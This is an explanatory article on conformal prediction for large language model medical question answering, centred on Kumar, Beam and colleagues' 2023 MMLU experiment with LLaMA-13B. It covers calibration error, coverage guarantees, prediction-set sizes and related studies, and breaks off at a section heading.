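# Andrew Beam and colleagues on conformal prediction for medical question answering with large language models

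## Andrew Beam's case for medical models that can say "I don't know"

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The user picks an error rate in advance, say 10%, and the method sizes the sets so that about 90% of them contain the right answer. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a large language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text. They tested it on four-option exam questions in 16 subjects, several of them medical.

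Andrew Beam is the last of that paper's seven authors. He wrote his doctoral thesis on Bayesian neural networks, which use a range of possible settings instead of one fixed set, and he started a lab in Harvard's epidemiology department in 2019. He is now chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a company that connects AI models to robotic laboratories, and a founding editor of *NEJM AI*, a medical AI journal. His current staff page, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Andrew Beam*, lists him as an adjunct associate professor of epidemiology, on leave only from his post at the medical school. People still introduce him with the slightly outdated description "a Harvard professor on leave", as the Harvard Office of Technology Development's *Biomedical Informatics Entrepreneurs Salon* did in February 2026.

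### Why one best guess is unsafe

Kompa, Snoek and Beam made the argument behind the 2023 experiment two years earlier in *Second opinion needed* (2021), a short perspective for doctors and engineers. They start from the fact that physicians automatically ask a colleague about an odd case. Most medical models can't do anything equivalent. They take in a patient's data and return one label or one risk score, and the output for a very unusual patient looks just like the output for a routine one. Beam and his colleagues point out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way of abstaining.

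They compare this with hurricane forecasting. A forecast gives the most likely point of landfall and a "cone of uncertainty" around it, and officials use the cone to plan evacuations. If the forecast gave only the most likely point, a town some way up the coast would have little reason to prepare.

"Uncertainty" can mean two things here. It can mean how close the predicted probability is to 50%, so a risk of 2% or 98% is a confident prediction and a risk near 50% is not. It can also mean how much that probability would differ if the model's developers had trained it on a slightly different sample of patients.

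Kompa and colleagues show the difference with two heart patients. They drew 1,000 random resamples from a public heart disease dataset, trained a simple statistical model on each, and measured how much the predicted risks varied. The two patients had fairly similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for the first and 15.3 for the second. One standard deviation below the second patient's average is just under 50%, so whether the model puts that patient's risk above 50% depends quite heavily on which patients were in the training data. They would flag the second patient and collect more information before a decision was made.

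A model can decide when to abstain by comparing expected penalties. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and some amount *c* in between for abstaining. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, so it should abstain whenever 1 − *p* is larger than *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the model should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Each hospital or clinic has to choose *c* for itself, because the formula doesn't determine it. A hospital with radiologists to spare can set *c* low and send them many cases, but a clinic with one doctor has to set it higher.

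A model that abstains can still show the physician its prediction, along with a warning that a person should look at the case. The perspective's best example is a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored left to right. A model that locates organs on a scan was probably trained on almost no patients like this, so a good estimate of its uncertainty would be high.

This argument seems right but incomplete. The authors expected uncertainty estimates to earn physicians' trust, but they ran no experiment with physicians to find out. A harder problem is that the rule above uses *p*, so a model that is wrong and very confident will never trigger it. The proposal therefore depends on how good the uncertainty estimates are.

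### Two disappointing tests

In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) measured coverage, the share of cases where a model's set or interval contains the truth. For classification, they built each set by adding labels from the most probable downward until the probabilities summed to 95%. They did not use conformal prediction because they wanted to know how well popular uncertainty methods did on their own.

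In the 2020 preprint by Kompa, Snoek and Beam, all seven methods had coverage above 99% on ordinary test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When the digits were rotated by 15 to 180 degrees, average coverage fell to 47% for a plain network and 71% for the best method, which reached that figure only by listing almost five of the ten digits per image.

This is a harsh test, because an upside-down 6 is a 9, and every method still reached 95% at 15 degrees. Sliding small photographs sideways did much less damage, and average coverage stayed between 92% and 98%. Heavier corruption of the photographs lowered coverage. The regression results are arguably more worrying, because nobody had altered the data. The researchers trained ensembles of 40 networks to predict quantities such as power plant output and wine quality, and used the spread of the 40 predictions as a 95%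 interval. Those intervals contained the true value between 39% and 92% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Kompa and colleagues judged the methods "likely insufficient for use in high-stakes, real-world applications", but they liked coverage as a measure. A clinician can understand "the set contains the right diagnosis 95 times in 100" without statistical training, and a set of possible diagnoses resembles the differential diagnosis clinicians already use, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

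Unlike those seven methods, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. The guarantee holds if the cases used to set the method's threshold and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Beam's group tried conformal prediction on chest X-rays the following year.

*Towards Reliable Zero Shot Classification in Self-Supervised Models with Conformal Prediction* (Kumar, Tuwani and colleagues, 2022) studies models that score how well an image matches a caption. Such a model can look for a disease that nobody labelled in its training data, which is called zero-shot classification. The user types "Cardiomegaly is present" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart) and reads the score. The weakness of this method is that the user's sentence may look nothing like the radiologists' reports that the model learned from.

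The team had 243,324 frontal X-rays with their reports. They trained one model on the findings and impression sections of each report and another on only the short impression section, and held out a tenth of the data to set the threshold. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold should have accepted 95% of the X-rays that showed a finding. It accepted between 15% and 56%, depending on the finding and the model, and the procedure missed its target rate in every setting they tried.

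The likely reason is that the threshold came from real reports, which often describe several conditions at once, while the queries were single short sentences about one condition, so the two kinds of text were not exchangeable. Restricting the test to X-rays with a single finding improved the results for edema (fluid in the lungs), where one model rose from 56% to 69%. But it worsened the results for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), so the mismatch had more than one source.

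Kumar and colleagues also measured how far each query was from the 500 most similar training captions. The model classified edema best, and its queries were the closest to the captions. It did worst on consolidation, whose queries were the farthest away. Four findings are thin evidence, and they present the distance as a useful heuristic and claim no guarantee for it.

### Why exam questions

The exchangeability problem is much easier to control with exam questions, at least within one subject, because researchers can split the questions at random, set the threshold on one half and test on the other. Beam's interest in exams predates this use of them, though, and he gives a different reason for it.

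In July 2025, Beam told the story of a childhood misdiagnosis on NEJM AI Grand Rounds, a podcast he normally co-hosts (*Can AI Accelerate Science?*, 2025). In sixth grade he had a violent barking cough, and his pediatrician diagnosed a sinus infection. It was whooping cough, and the symptoms were typical, but the pediatrician had never seen a case. Beam's mother worked it out because she remembered her own mother having it. Beam concludes that human recall is biased and that computers could do better. The episode also fits the 2021 perspective rather well, because an expert met a case outside his experience and gave a single best guess.

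As a postdoctoral researcher, Beam wanted to build a program that could make diagnoses, but differential diagnoses are hard to grade because experts disagree about what belongs on the list. The US Medical Licensing Examination is easier to grade because each question has one correct answer. There are also plenty of human scores to compare against, and practice questions can serve as training data. In a 2017 conference talk, Beam proposed Step 1, the first part of the exam, as a benchmark for medical AI.

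His team then tried to build a model that could pass it. Harvard Medical School described the goal as a neural network on a par with a second-year medical student, and the Harvard Gazette (2019) reported that the researchers fed their "proto-med student" basic science textbooks and then scientific literature. The models were small networks of an older type, trained on limited data. Beam says they got about 40% of the questions right, which he believes was among the strongest results at the time.

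Years before the 2023 paper, they could also display a model's uncertainty about a medical case by showing how the probability of each diagnosis changed word by word. Beam's favourite demonstration was the case of a one-year-old with four days of fever. When the words "strawberry tongue" appeared, the probability of Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels, jumped and the probabilities of the alternatives fell.

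General-purpose language models later passed the exam without being built for it, and by 2025 Beam and his co-host were treating a pass as unremarkable. Beam calls Step 1 "a necessary but not sufficient condition to be a doctor", and the same limit applies to any method tested on exam questions. An exam writer has already chosen the relevant facts and put the right answer among the options, but a doctor seeing a patient has to find both.

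On NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Beam was asked what keeps language models from becoming trusted decision tools in clinics. He named reliability first, with hallucination (fluent invention of false statements) as the obvious example, and then practical gaps in what the software could do. A few minutes later he said he considers the core problem of diagnosis, estimating the correct probability of a disease given the symptoms, to be largely solved. The two answers are compatible if the probabilities are good overall but still badly wrong in particular cases. About a year after moving to a company himself, he also said that academics should do the testing, as "trusted auditors", because companies have perverse incentives when they evaluate their own products.

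### From answer letters to probabilities

Given a text, a language model computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment. To score the answers to a multiple-choice question, researchers write out the question and its four options, end the text with something like "The correct answer is option:", and read the scores for the letters A, B, C and D. They ignore all other continuations.

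The four scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Researchers turn them into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all four. For example, if options A to D score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the powers are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. Dividing by that sum gives option probabilities of 64% for A, 24% for B, 9% for C and 3% for D, so the model's answer is A.

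They always sum to 100%, even when all four options are wrong, so they can't express "none of these".

Is the 64% worth anything? It is if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right: of all the answers it gives at 64%, about 64% should be correct. To check, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group with its actual accuracy. Here is an invented model on 100 questions:

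| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 points. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap, 20 points. The model is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low. These errors nearly cancel in the totals, where average confidence is 76% and accuracy is 75%, so the model would look very well calibrated if we compared only those two figures.

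A low ECE is desirable, but it doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. A model that gave every option 25% and was right a quarter of the time would have an ECE of zero and be useless. A model with a low ECE can also have a high MCE, and the poorly calibrated group might be the one a clinician cares about. Most importantly, both metrics describe questions that have already been marked. A hospital that can tolerate one miss in ten can't use ECE to turn that requirement into a rule for which answers to trust.

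In 2023 Kumar and colleagues set out to supply such a rule. The user would first choose an acceptable error rate, and the method would have to meet it using only the probabilities the model already assigned to the answer options and a set of held-out questions with known answers. It also had to work without retraining, because retraining a large language model is expensive and outsiders can reach many of these models only through a company's interface.

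## How conformal prediction turns answer probabilities into a set of options

Kumar and colleagues took their rule from conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed in the late 1990s. Most people now use a version that needs less computation, split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002 according to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). In this version, the held-out questions with known answers are called calibration questions.

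### Setting the threshold

The first step is to score the model on each calibration question by subtracting the probability it gave to the correct option from 1. If the model gave the correct option a probability of 85%, the score is 0.15, and if it gave 5%, the score is 0.95. Statisticians call this the LAC score, after the "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers" that Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman described in 2019.

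Next, sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean "round up". That score is the threshold. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Here are 19 invented scores:

0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.67, 0.72, 0.78, 0.83, **0.88**, 0.95

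The 18th smallest score is 0.88. The correct option for a new question is unknown, so the method scores each of the four options as if it were correct and keeps those that score 0.88 or less. An option therefore stays if the model gives it a probability of at least 12%.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Options kept | Set size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | A | 1 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | A, B, C | 3 |
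| 0.30, 0.27, 0.23, 0.20 | A, B, C, D | 4 |

On the second question, the model's single best guess would be A, but the set also includes B and C, which are still plausible. On the third question, the set includes every option, so a clinician learns only that the model can't narrow down the answer.

A set can also be empty, though not in this example, because the most probable of four options always has at least 25%. If a stronger model gave the correct option at least 60% on nine questions out of ten, the cut-off would be around 60%, and a question whose top option had 45% would get an empty set. Kompa and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign that no label is probable enough, which makes it a form of abstention. An empty set can't contain the correct answer, so it also counts toward the 10% error allowance.

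### Why the guarantee holds

The 19 calibration questions and the new one each have a score for their correct option, although we can't see the new question's score. If all 20 questions are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 20th. The set includes the correct option exactly when its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. This means the new score must rank between 1st and 18th among the 20, and the chance of that is 18/20, or 90%. For any *n* large enough to give a threshold, the chance is ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives this standard proof in full. Ties between scores can only increase coverage.

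The formula includes the "+ 1" because the new question is ranked along with the calibration questions. With 50 calibration questions and a 90% target, the formula gives the 46th smallest score, for coverage of 46/51, or 90.2%. Using the 45th, because 45 is 90% of 50, would give coverage of only 45/51, or 88.2%.

Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable. As Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, this means that reordering the questions doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If researchers shuffle a fixed pool of 100 exam questions and use half for calibration, the two halves aren't independent, because a question in one half can't also be in the other. The questions are still exchangeable with one another, although shuffling doesn't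 make them exchangeable with patients.

A user can break the guarantee even when the data are exchangeable. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes someone who tries two models on the calibration set, keeps the more accurate one, and then sets the threshold on the same data. The guarantee no longer applies, because the chosen model may have done better partly by luck on those cases. Using the calibration questions to choose between prompts would presumably cause the same problem.

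### What happens when the probabilities are bad

Coverage holds even when the option probabilities are inaccurate, because the proof uses only the ranks of the scores. But inaccurate probabilities can make the sets larger. If an overconfident model puts 99% on a wrong option in more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the correct option gets at most 1% in those questions. The threshold then rises to at least 0.99, and options with a probability of 1% or even less get into the sets.

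Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets become random selections of labels, just large enough to meet the coverage target. We can calculate that size for four options and 90% coverage. Random scores are unrelated to which option is correct, so each option is included 90% of the time, and the average set has 3.6 options. For any result on four-option questions at 90% coverage, an average set size near 3.6 is therefore hardly better than noise.

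The model from the discussion of calibration error that gives every option 25% does slightly worse still. All its scores are 0.75, so every option ties with the threshold and every set contains all four, which would show that the model doesn't distinguish between them.

### How many calibration questions are enough

The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of both the new question and the calibration questions. Once the researchers have set the threshold, the true coverage on future questions is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%.

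If the questions are independent draws from one population, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability, the true coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta(*n* + 1 − *l*, *l*) distribution, where *n* is the number of calibration questions and *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. In the 2023 experiment, the subjects with the fewest questions left about 50 for calibration. At α = 0.1 this gives Beta(46, 5), with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. About 43% of calibration sets this size lead to true coverage below 90%, and about 11% lead to coverage below 85%. Testing on only 50 further questions adds more noise, which raises the standard deviation of the *measured* coverage in a single trial to nearly 6 points. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that individual trials can miss the target, and they averaged over 100 random splits.

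A hospital that sets its threshold once cannot average its coverage over 100 splits. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), the guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution of coverage, while the lower tail determines how often a user gets a calibration set that gives low coverage. The obvious remedy is more calibration data, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

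A hospital with only 50 calibration questions can set a stricter threshold. Using the 49th smallest score rather than the 46th raises the chance of at least 90% true coverage from 57% to 97%. Average coverage is then 96%, so the sets are larger than a 90% target requires.

If there are no tied scores, average coverage is at most 1/(*n* + 1) above the target of 1 − α. With 50 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the upper limit is about 92%.

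The method also needs a minimum number of calibration questions. The position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ can't exceed *n*, the number of scores, so *n* must be at least 1/α − 1. A 10% error rate therefore requires at least 9 questions, and a 1% error rate requires at least 99. With fewer, the method has to keep every option for every new question. The larger minimum matters in medicine, because a 10% chance of missing the right diagnosis will often be too high.

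### Coverage for the average patient

The guarantee so far is marginal coverage, an average over all questions. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, a 90% chance of being right for someone with exactly their characteristics. Kompa and colleagues compare marginal coverage to telling a patient the average five-year survival rate for people with their cancer, and conditional coverage to giving a rate based on that patient's own clinical features.

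Marginal coverage, which is averaged over all patients, can differ greatly from coverage within a particular group. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Marginal coverage allows this if the predictions for older patients are right often enough to keep the overall rate at 95%.

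Without further assumptions, no method can produce useful sets while guaranteeing every patient a 90% chance that the set contains the right answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that a method with this guarantee for every possible population would have to include each option, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. With four options, its sets would contain at least 3.6 options on average, the same as noise would give.

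The proof relies on no two patients being exactly alike. The calibration data therefore contain no exact match for the new patient, and they can't rule out a population in which patients like this one have a quite different diagnosis. A method that must be safe in all such populations has to allow for every option. If we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, good approximations are possible with enough data, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

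Barber and colleagues also considered the weaker goal of 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. They found that no method can do essentially better than running the ordinary procedure at 99.5% coverage, which produces much larger sets.

Naming the groups in advance and setting a separate threshold for each makes the guarantee hold within every group, by the same ranking argument. The 2023 experiment in effect did this by calibrating each exam subject separately. But each group needs enough calibration questions of its own. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of uncertainty in clinical question answering, set aside 320 for each medical specialty. At a 10% error rate, that would bring the standard deviation of coverage down to about 1.7 percentage points.

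Groups can also be defined by the true diagnosis. A cancer screening program could require 95% coverage both for people who have cancer and for people who don't. Otherwise, it could reach 95% coverage overall while missing many cancers, because most people screened are healthy.

### Other ways to score an option

The ranking proof works for any score, so researchers can look for better ones. The LAC score gives the smallest sets on average, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, but it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) are meant to correct this with a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely option down to the correct one. In the second question above, if B is correct, the APS score is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80, while the LAC score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. APS can improve the balance between groups, but it still guarantees only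 marginal coverage.

Another approach is to train a score to make the sets small. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to compute such a score from the language model's scores for the answer letters and its internal representation of the question. They then set the threshold on separate data, as the guarantee requires.

They compared the trained score with ordinary option probabilities at a 95% target, using three models and three datasets with 4, 10 or 15 options per question. In 17 of the 27 combinations, the sets shrank significantly with no significant loss of coverage. In six more, the sets shrank but coverage also fell. On four-option questions from MMLU, the 57-subject benchmark that also supplied the 2023 exam questions, training helped most for the model whose original sets were largest. Gemma-2's average set shrank from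 2.94 options to 2.40, while Llama-3's shrank only from 2.56 to 2.53 and Phi-3's from 2.21 to 2.16.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Kumar and colleagues write that conformal prediction suits models behind commercial interfaces because it doesn't require direct access to the model. That is true of the general method, but the LAC score needs the option probabilities, and some interfaces return only text. They didn't have this problem in their experiment because they used an open model. Trained scores like Vishwakarma's need even more access.

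One workaround is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 17 of 20 replies choose the correct option, its estimated probability is 85% and its score is 0.15. This is a crude estimate. Su, Luo and colleagues calculate in *API Is Enough* (2024) that estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would take 9,604 replies per question. They argue that this precision is unnecessary, because conformal prediction uses only the ranking of the scores.

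Many scores still tie when the number of replies is small, because 20 replies allow only 21 different frequencies. The threshold then often falls on a large group of tied options, and the set includes them all. Su and colleagues break the ties by also measuring how scattered the replies to a question are and how similar in meaning each reply is to the most common one.

They tested this on the same 16 MMLU subjects as the 2023 paper, with 20 replies per question and a 20% error rate. Their score gave the smallest sets, or tied for the smallest, in 12 subjects, even though the two competing methods had access to the model's probabilities. This is encouraging, but the model was Llama-2-13B, an open model that they treated as closed. They didn't test commercial models such as GPT-4 because of the cost.

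Plain counting can fail badly on medical questions. Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it with four small open models in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. On MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, both Qwen2.5 models produced sets of all four options at every error rate from 10% to 50%, probably because they often gave the same wrong answer 20 times in a row. The correct option then has a frequency of zero and a score of 1. If this happens on more than a fraction α of the calibration questions, the threshold is also 1 and no option is excluded.

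Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. On MedMCQA, another medical dataset, it reports that one Llama model's sets contained all four options at a target error rate of 10%, but also that they missed the answer 13% to 20% of the time, which is impossible if they contain every option.

It isn't clear how much information is lost by counting. Ke and colleagues found that the model's own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than counting did in 11 of 12 comparisons, including the one with Qwen2.5-3B on MedMCQA. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports the opposite for that model and dataset, with counting ahead by 2%.

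## What the 2023 experiment found about coverage, set size and confidence

Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. They used 16 MMLU subjects with at least 100 questions each. Four are medical (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine), and the rest range from college chemistry to marketing and formal logic. The "clinical knowledge" questions are not all strictly clinical. Of the five that the authors print, one is about the key attribute in marathon running (stamina) and another is about repeated sprints.

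Each prompt began with one solved example question. It then described the model as the "world's best expert" in the subject, gave the test question with its four options, and ended with "The correct answer is option:". GPT-4 wrote the examples and the researchers checked them. Examples from MMLU itself led to similar accuracy but made the prompts longer. The researchers ran every test question with ten different examples and averaged the ten sets of option probabilities. Averaging reduces noise but also lowers confidence when different prompts favor different answers. If A gets 90% under half of the prompts and B gets 90% under the other half, neither can average more than 50%.

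The prompt also told the model to "Reason step-by-step", but this could hardly have had its usual effect, because the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after "option:", before the model could write any reasoning. The experiment therefore measured LLaMA-13B's first guess, whereas people now usually let a model work through a hard question before it answers.

Within each subject, the researchers used a random half of the questions for calibration and the other half for testing, and they averaged the results over 100 such splits. They had tried several prompt styles before choosing one. If they compared those styles on the same questions, the measured coverage wouldn't suffer, because the choice would have affected calibration and test questions alike. A hospital that tuned its prompt on calibration questions and then used it for new patients could get lower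 coverage, because the new cases would have played no part in the tuning.

### Small average errors and a few large ones

The option probabilities were fairly well calibrated on average. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 1% in subjects such as professional medicine to 7% in marketing. The maximum calibration error (MCE) was much larger, at 19% in professional medicine, 30% in college medicine and 73% in formal logic.

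The gap of 73 points probably comes from a handful of questions. The worst group's gap multiplied by its share of the questions can't exceed the ECE. Formal logic had an ECE of 4%, so its worst group held at most about 6% of the questions. In the two medical subjects, the worst group held less than a tenth. With so few questions, chance alone can produce a big gap. The MCE figures are a reason to distrust the model's confidence in places, but they are weak evidence of where it is unreliable.

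Marketing had the smallest prediction sets of all 16 subjects, even though it had the worst expected calibration error (ECE). Professional medicine tied for the best ECE, but its sets usually included most of the answer options.

### Coverage slightly above the target

The table shows the results for the four medical subjects and for marketing and formal logic, which had the smallest and largest sets. The "random" columns, calculated for this report as a comparison, show the average set size that random selection would need for the same coverage, which is four times the coverage.

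| Subject | Coverage (90% target) | Set size | Random | Coverage (80% target) | Set size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 92% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 81% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | 91% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 82% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| College medicine | 92% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 82% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Professional medicine | 91% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 82% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Marketing | 91% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 81% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
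| Formal logic | 92% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 82% | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Kumar and colleagues report a margin with each coverage figure, such as ±6% for professional medicine and ±1% for marketing, but don't explain what it measures. The marketing margin is too small to be the spread between single splits, and the professional medicine margin is too large to be the uncertainty of an average over 100 splits.

All 16 subjects met both targets, as the theory predicts. With at least 50 calibration questions and no tied scores, average coverage should fall between 90% and about 92%, but in eight subjects it was 93% or 94%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives a standard deviation of only 0.6 points for an average over 100 splits of this size.

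The 2023 paper does not explain the excess. It may come from a rounding rule in common software. Angelopoulos and Bates's sample code finds the threshold with a standard Python function, set to round up. With 50 scores and a 90% target, that function returns the 47th smallest score instead of the 46th, which is the correct one under the formula. Coverage then averages 47/51, or 92.2%. At the 80% target, the same one-rank error gives 82.4%, and the eight subjects in question had 82% or 83%. They are also the eight smallest subjects, where one extra rank affects coverage most.

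This fits well, though it doesn't quite reach 94%, and it remains a guess about what the 2023 code did. Lu and Kumar published the saved option probabilities and the notebook for these experiments in *ConformalLLM*, so anyone can check without running the model. The practical harm is small in any case, because an extra rank makes the sets slightly larger than necessary, which is safer than making them too small.

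### How much the sets narrow the choice

Any model can meet the coverage target, so set size is the informative result. In the medical subjects, sets at the 90% target were only slightly smaller than random ones, averaging 3.2 to 3.4 options compared with 3.6 or 3.7 for random selection. In formal logic, the sets were no smaller than random ones.

Each question has three wrong options. The professional medicine sets had 3.4 options on average and contained the right one 91% of the time, so on average they kept about 2.5 wrong options and removed about 0.5. Across the four medical subjects, the method removed between 17% and 24% of the wrong options, while random sets would have removed 8% or 9%. In marketing, the method removed half.

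Allowing the sets to miss the right answer more often lets them exclude more wrong options. At the 80% target, the medical sets removed 31% to 37% of the wrong options, but they also left out the right answer almost one time in five. It's hard to imagine a doctor finding the sets at either target very useful as a differential diagnosis.

Researchers often treat set size as a measure of uncertainty, and Zhang and Bates (2026) give a theoretical basis for this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*. They define a penalty of 1 for every option in the set, plus 1/λ if the set misses the right answer. The set with the lowest expected penalty keeps every option whose probability is at least λ, and the LAC score produces the same kind of set. They prove that when a model gets extra information, average set size falls by an amount between two measures of how much the information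 helps, apart from errors in calibration and in the model's probabilities.

Their penalty also implies how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary option. In the worked example with 19 calibration questions, the cut-off was 12%, which is the best choice for someone who thinks a miss is about eight times as bad as one unnecessary option (1/0.12 is 8.3). A clinician might well consider a missed diagnosis worse than that, and the sets would then have to be larger still.

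Vishwakarma and colleagues found that the scores researchers commonly compute from a model's answer letters often gave large sets with models newer than LLaMA-13B, too. The choice of score seems to matter. *Uncertainty aware LLM*, a review of more than 100 studies, finds that methods that don't use the model's scores for the answer letters tend to produce smaller sets and land closer to the target coverage. Those studies used different models and datasets, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

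Vishwakarma and colleagues also used the sets without needing a person to read them, by deleting the excluded options and asking the model the same question again with the shorter list. This improved accuracy over asking once, and it worked better when the sets were small. LLaMA-13B's medical sets often excluded no options, in which case the second question would have been identical to the first.

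### Set size and the model's own confidence

In every subject, LLaMA-13B's top answer was right more often when the prediction set was smaller. Kumar and colleagues describe the correlation as strong and propose using it for selective classification. In a disease screening program, for example, highly uncertain predictions would go to a person for review instead of being shown to the user. The authors chart the relationship but don't give accuracy figures or report how many questions got a one-option set.

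I don't doubt the correlation, but it was more or less bound to appear.

 

With the 12% cut-off, only one option remains if each of the other three has less than 12%, so the top option must have more than 64%. One-option sets therefore occur on questions where the model was already confident, and sorting the questions by the top option's probability would select much the same ones. The calibration questions contribute only the cut-off, a single number per subject with a known average error, so they add no evidence about which particular answers are right.

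Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, make the same objection to several earlier studies that kept only one-label sets to raise accuracy. In their test on seven skin conditions, the one-label sets contained the right diagnosis more often than the target rate. They attribute this to the neural network's confidence, and argue that conformal prediction adds nothing over using the most confident predictions directly.

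They also use an example with two possible labels to show how little one can infer about one-label sets from the coverage guarantee. With 90% coverage, 80% of cases might get a single correct label, 10% a single wrong label and 10% both labels. Coverage would also be 90% if 90% of cases got both labels and 10% got a single wrong label, but then every one-label set would be wrong.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into a formula for two-label problems. Since a set with both labels always contains the correct answer and an empty set never does, the error rate among one-label sets is (ε − *E*)/*S*, where ε is the overall error rate, *E* is the share of empty sets and *S* is the share of one-label sets. With four options, sets of two or three can also leave out the correct answer, so the formula gives only an upper limit on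 the error rate among one-label sets.

That is why the missing share of one-option sets matters, although the published averages do put an upper limit on it. In college medicine and professional medicine, the average of 3.4 options per set is 0.6 below the maximum of 4. A one-option set is 3 below the maximum, so at most a fifth of the sets in either subject can have had one option. In clinical knowledge the limit is about 27%. A screening program that showed only one-option answers would therefore have sent roughly three-quarters or more of these medical questions to a person.

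For professional medicine, with an overall error rate of 9% and a one-option share of 20%, the guarantee alone would allow up to 45% of the one-option answers to be wrong. The actual results were much better. Kumar and colleagues report that one-option sets were right close to 90% of the time in most subjects, but the method doesn't guarantee that accuracy for other models or questions, or even for these.

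Angelopoulos and Bates describe a separate procedure that can guarantee a limit on the error rate among the answers shown. It looks for a cut-off on the top option's probability above which that rate is acceptable, even after allowing for chance. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence requires at least 22 calibration questions above the cut-off, even if the model answers all of them correctly. If a subject has 50 calibration questions and a fifth of them get one-option sets, only 10 are available.

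*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two approaches by selecting the confident cases and building prediction sets only for those. The sets were much smaller than standard ones, as expected when the average excludes the hard cases.

Set size is also a coarse signal. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes that set size can express only as many levels of uncertainty as there are labels. With a 12% cut-off, a question whose top option has 66% and one whose top option has 99% can both get a one-option set. The galaxy study also uses a finer measure, the coverage level at which the set grows from one label to two.

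None of this helps when the probabilities themselves are misleading. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, argue that errors in softmax probabilities carry over to the prediction sets built from them, so a confident mistake can get a small set. Part of the problem is that softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, so scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give exactly the same probabilities as scores of 12, 11, 10 and 9. In their experiments, adding a measure computed from the raw scores made the sets smaller on average and matched their size more closely to the difficulty of each case.

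### Why small sets miss more often

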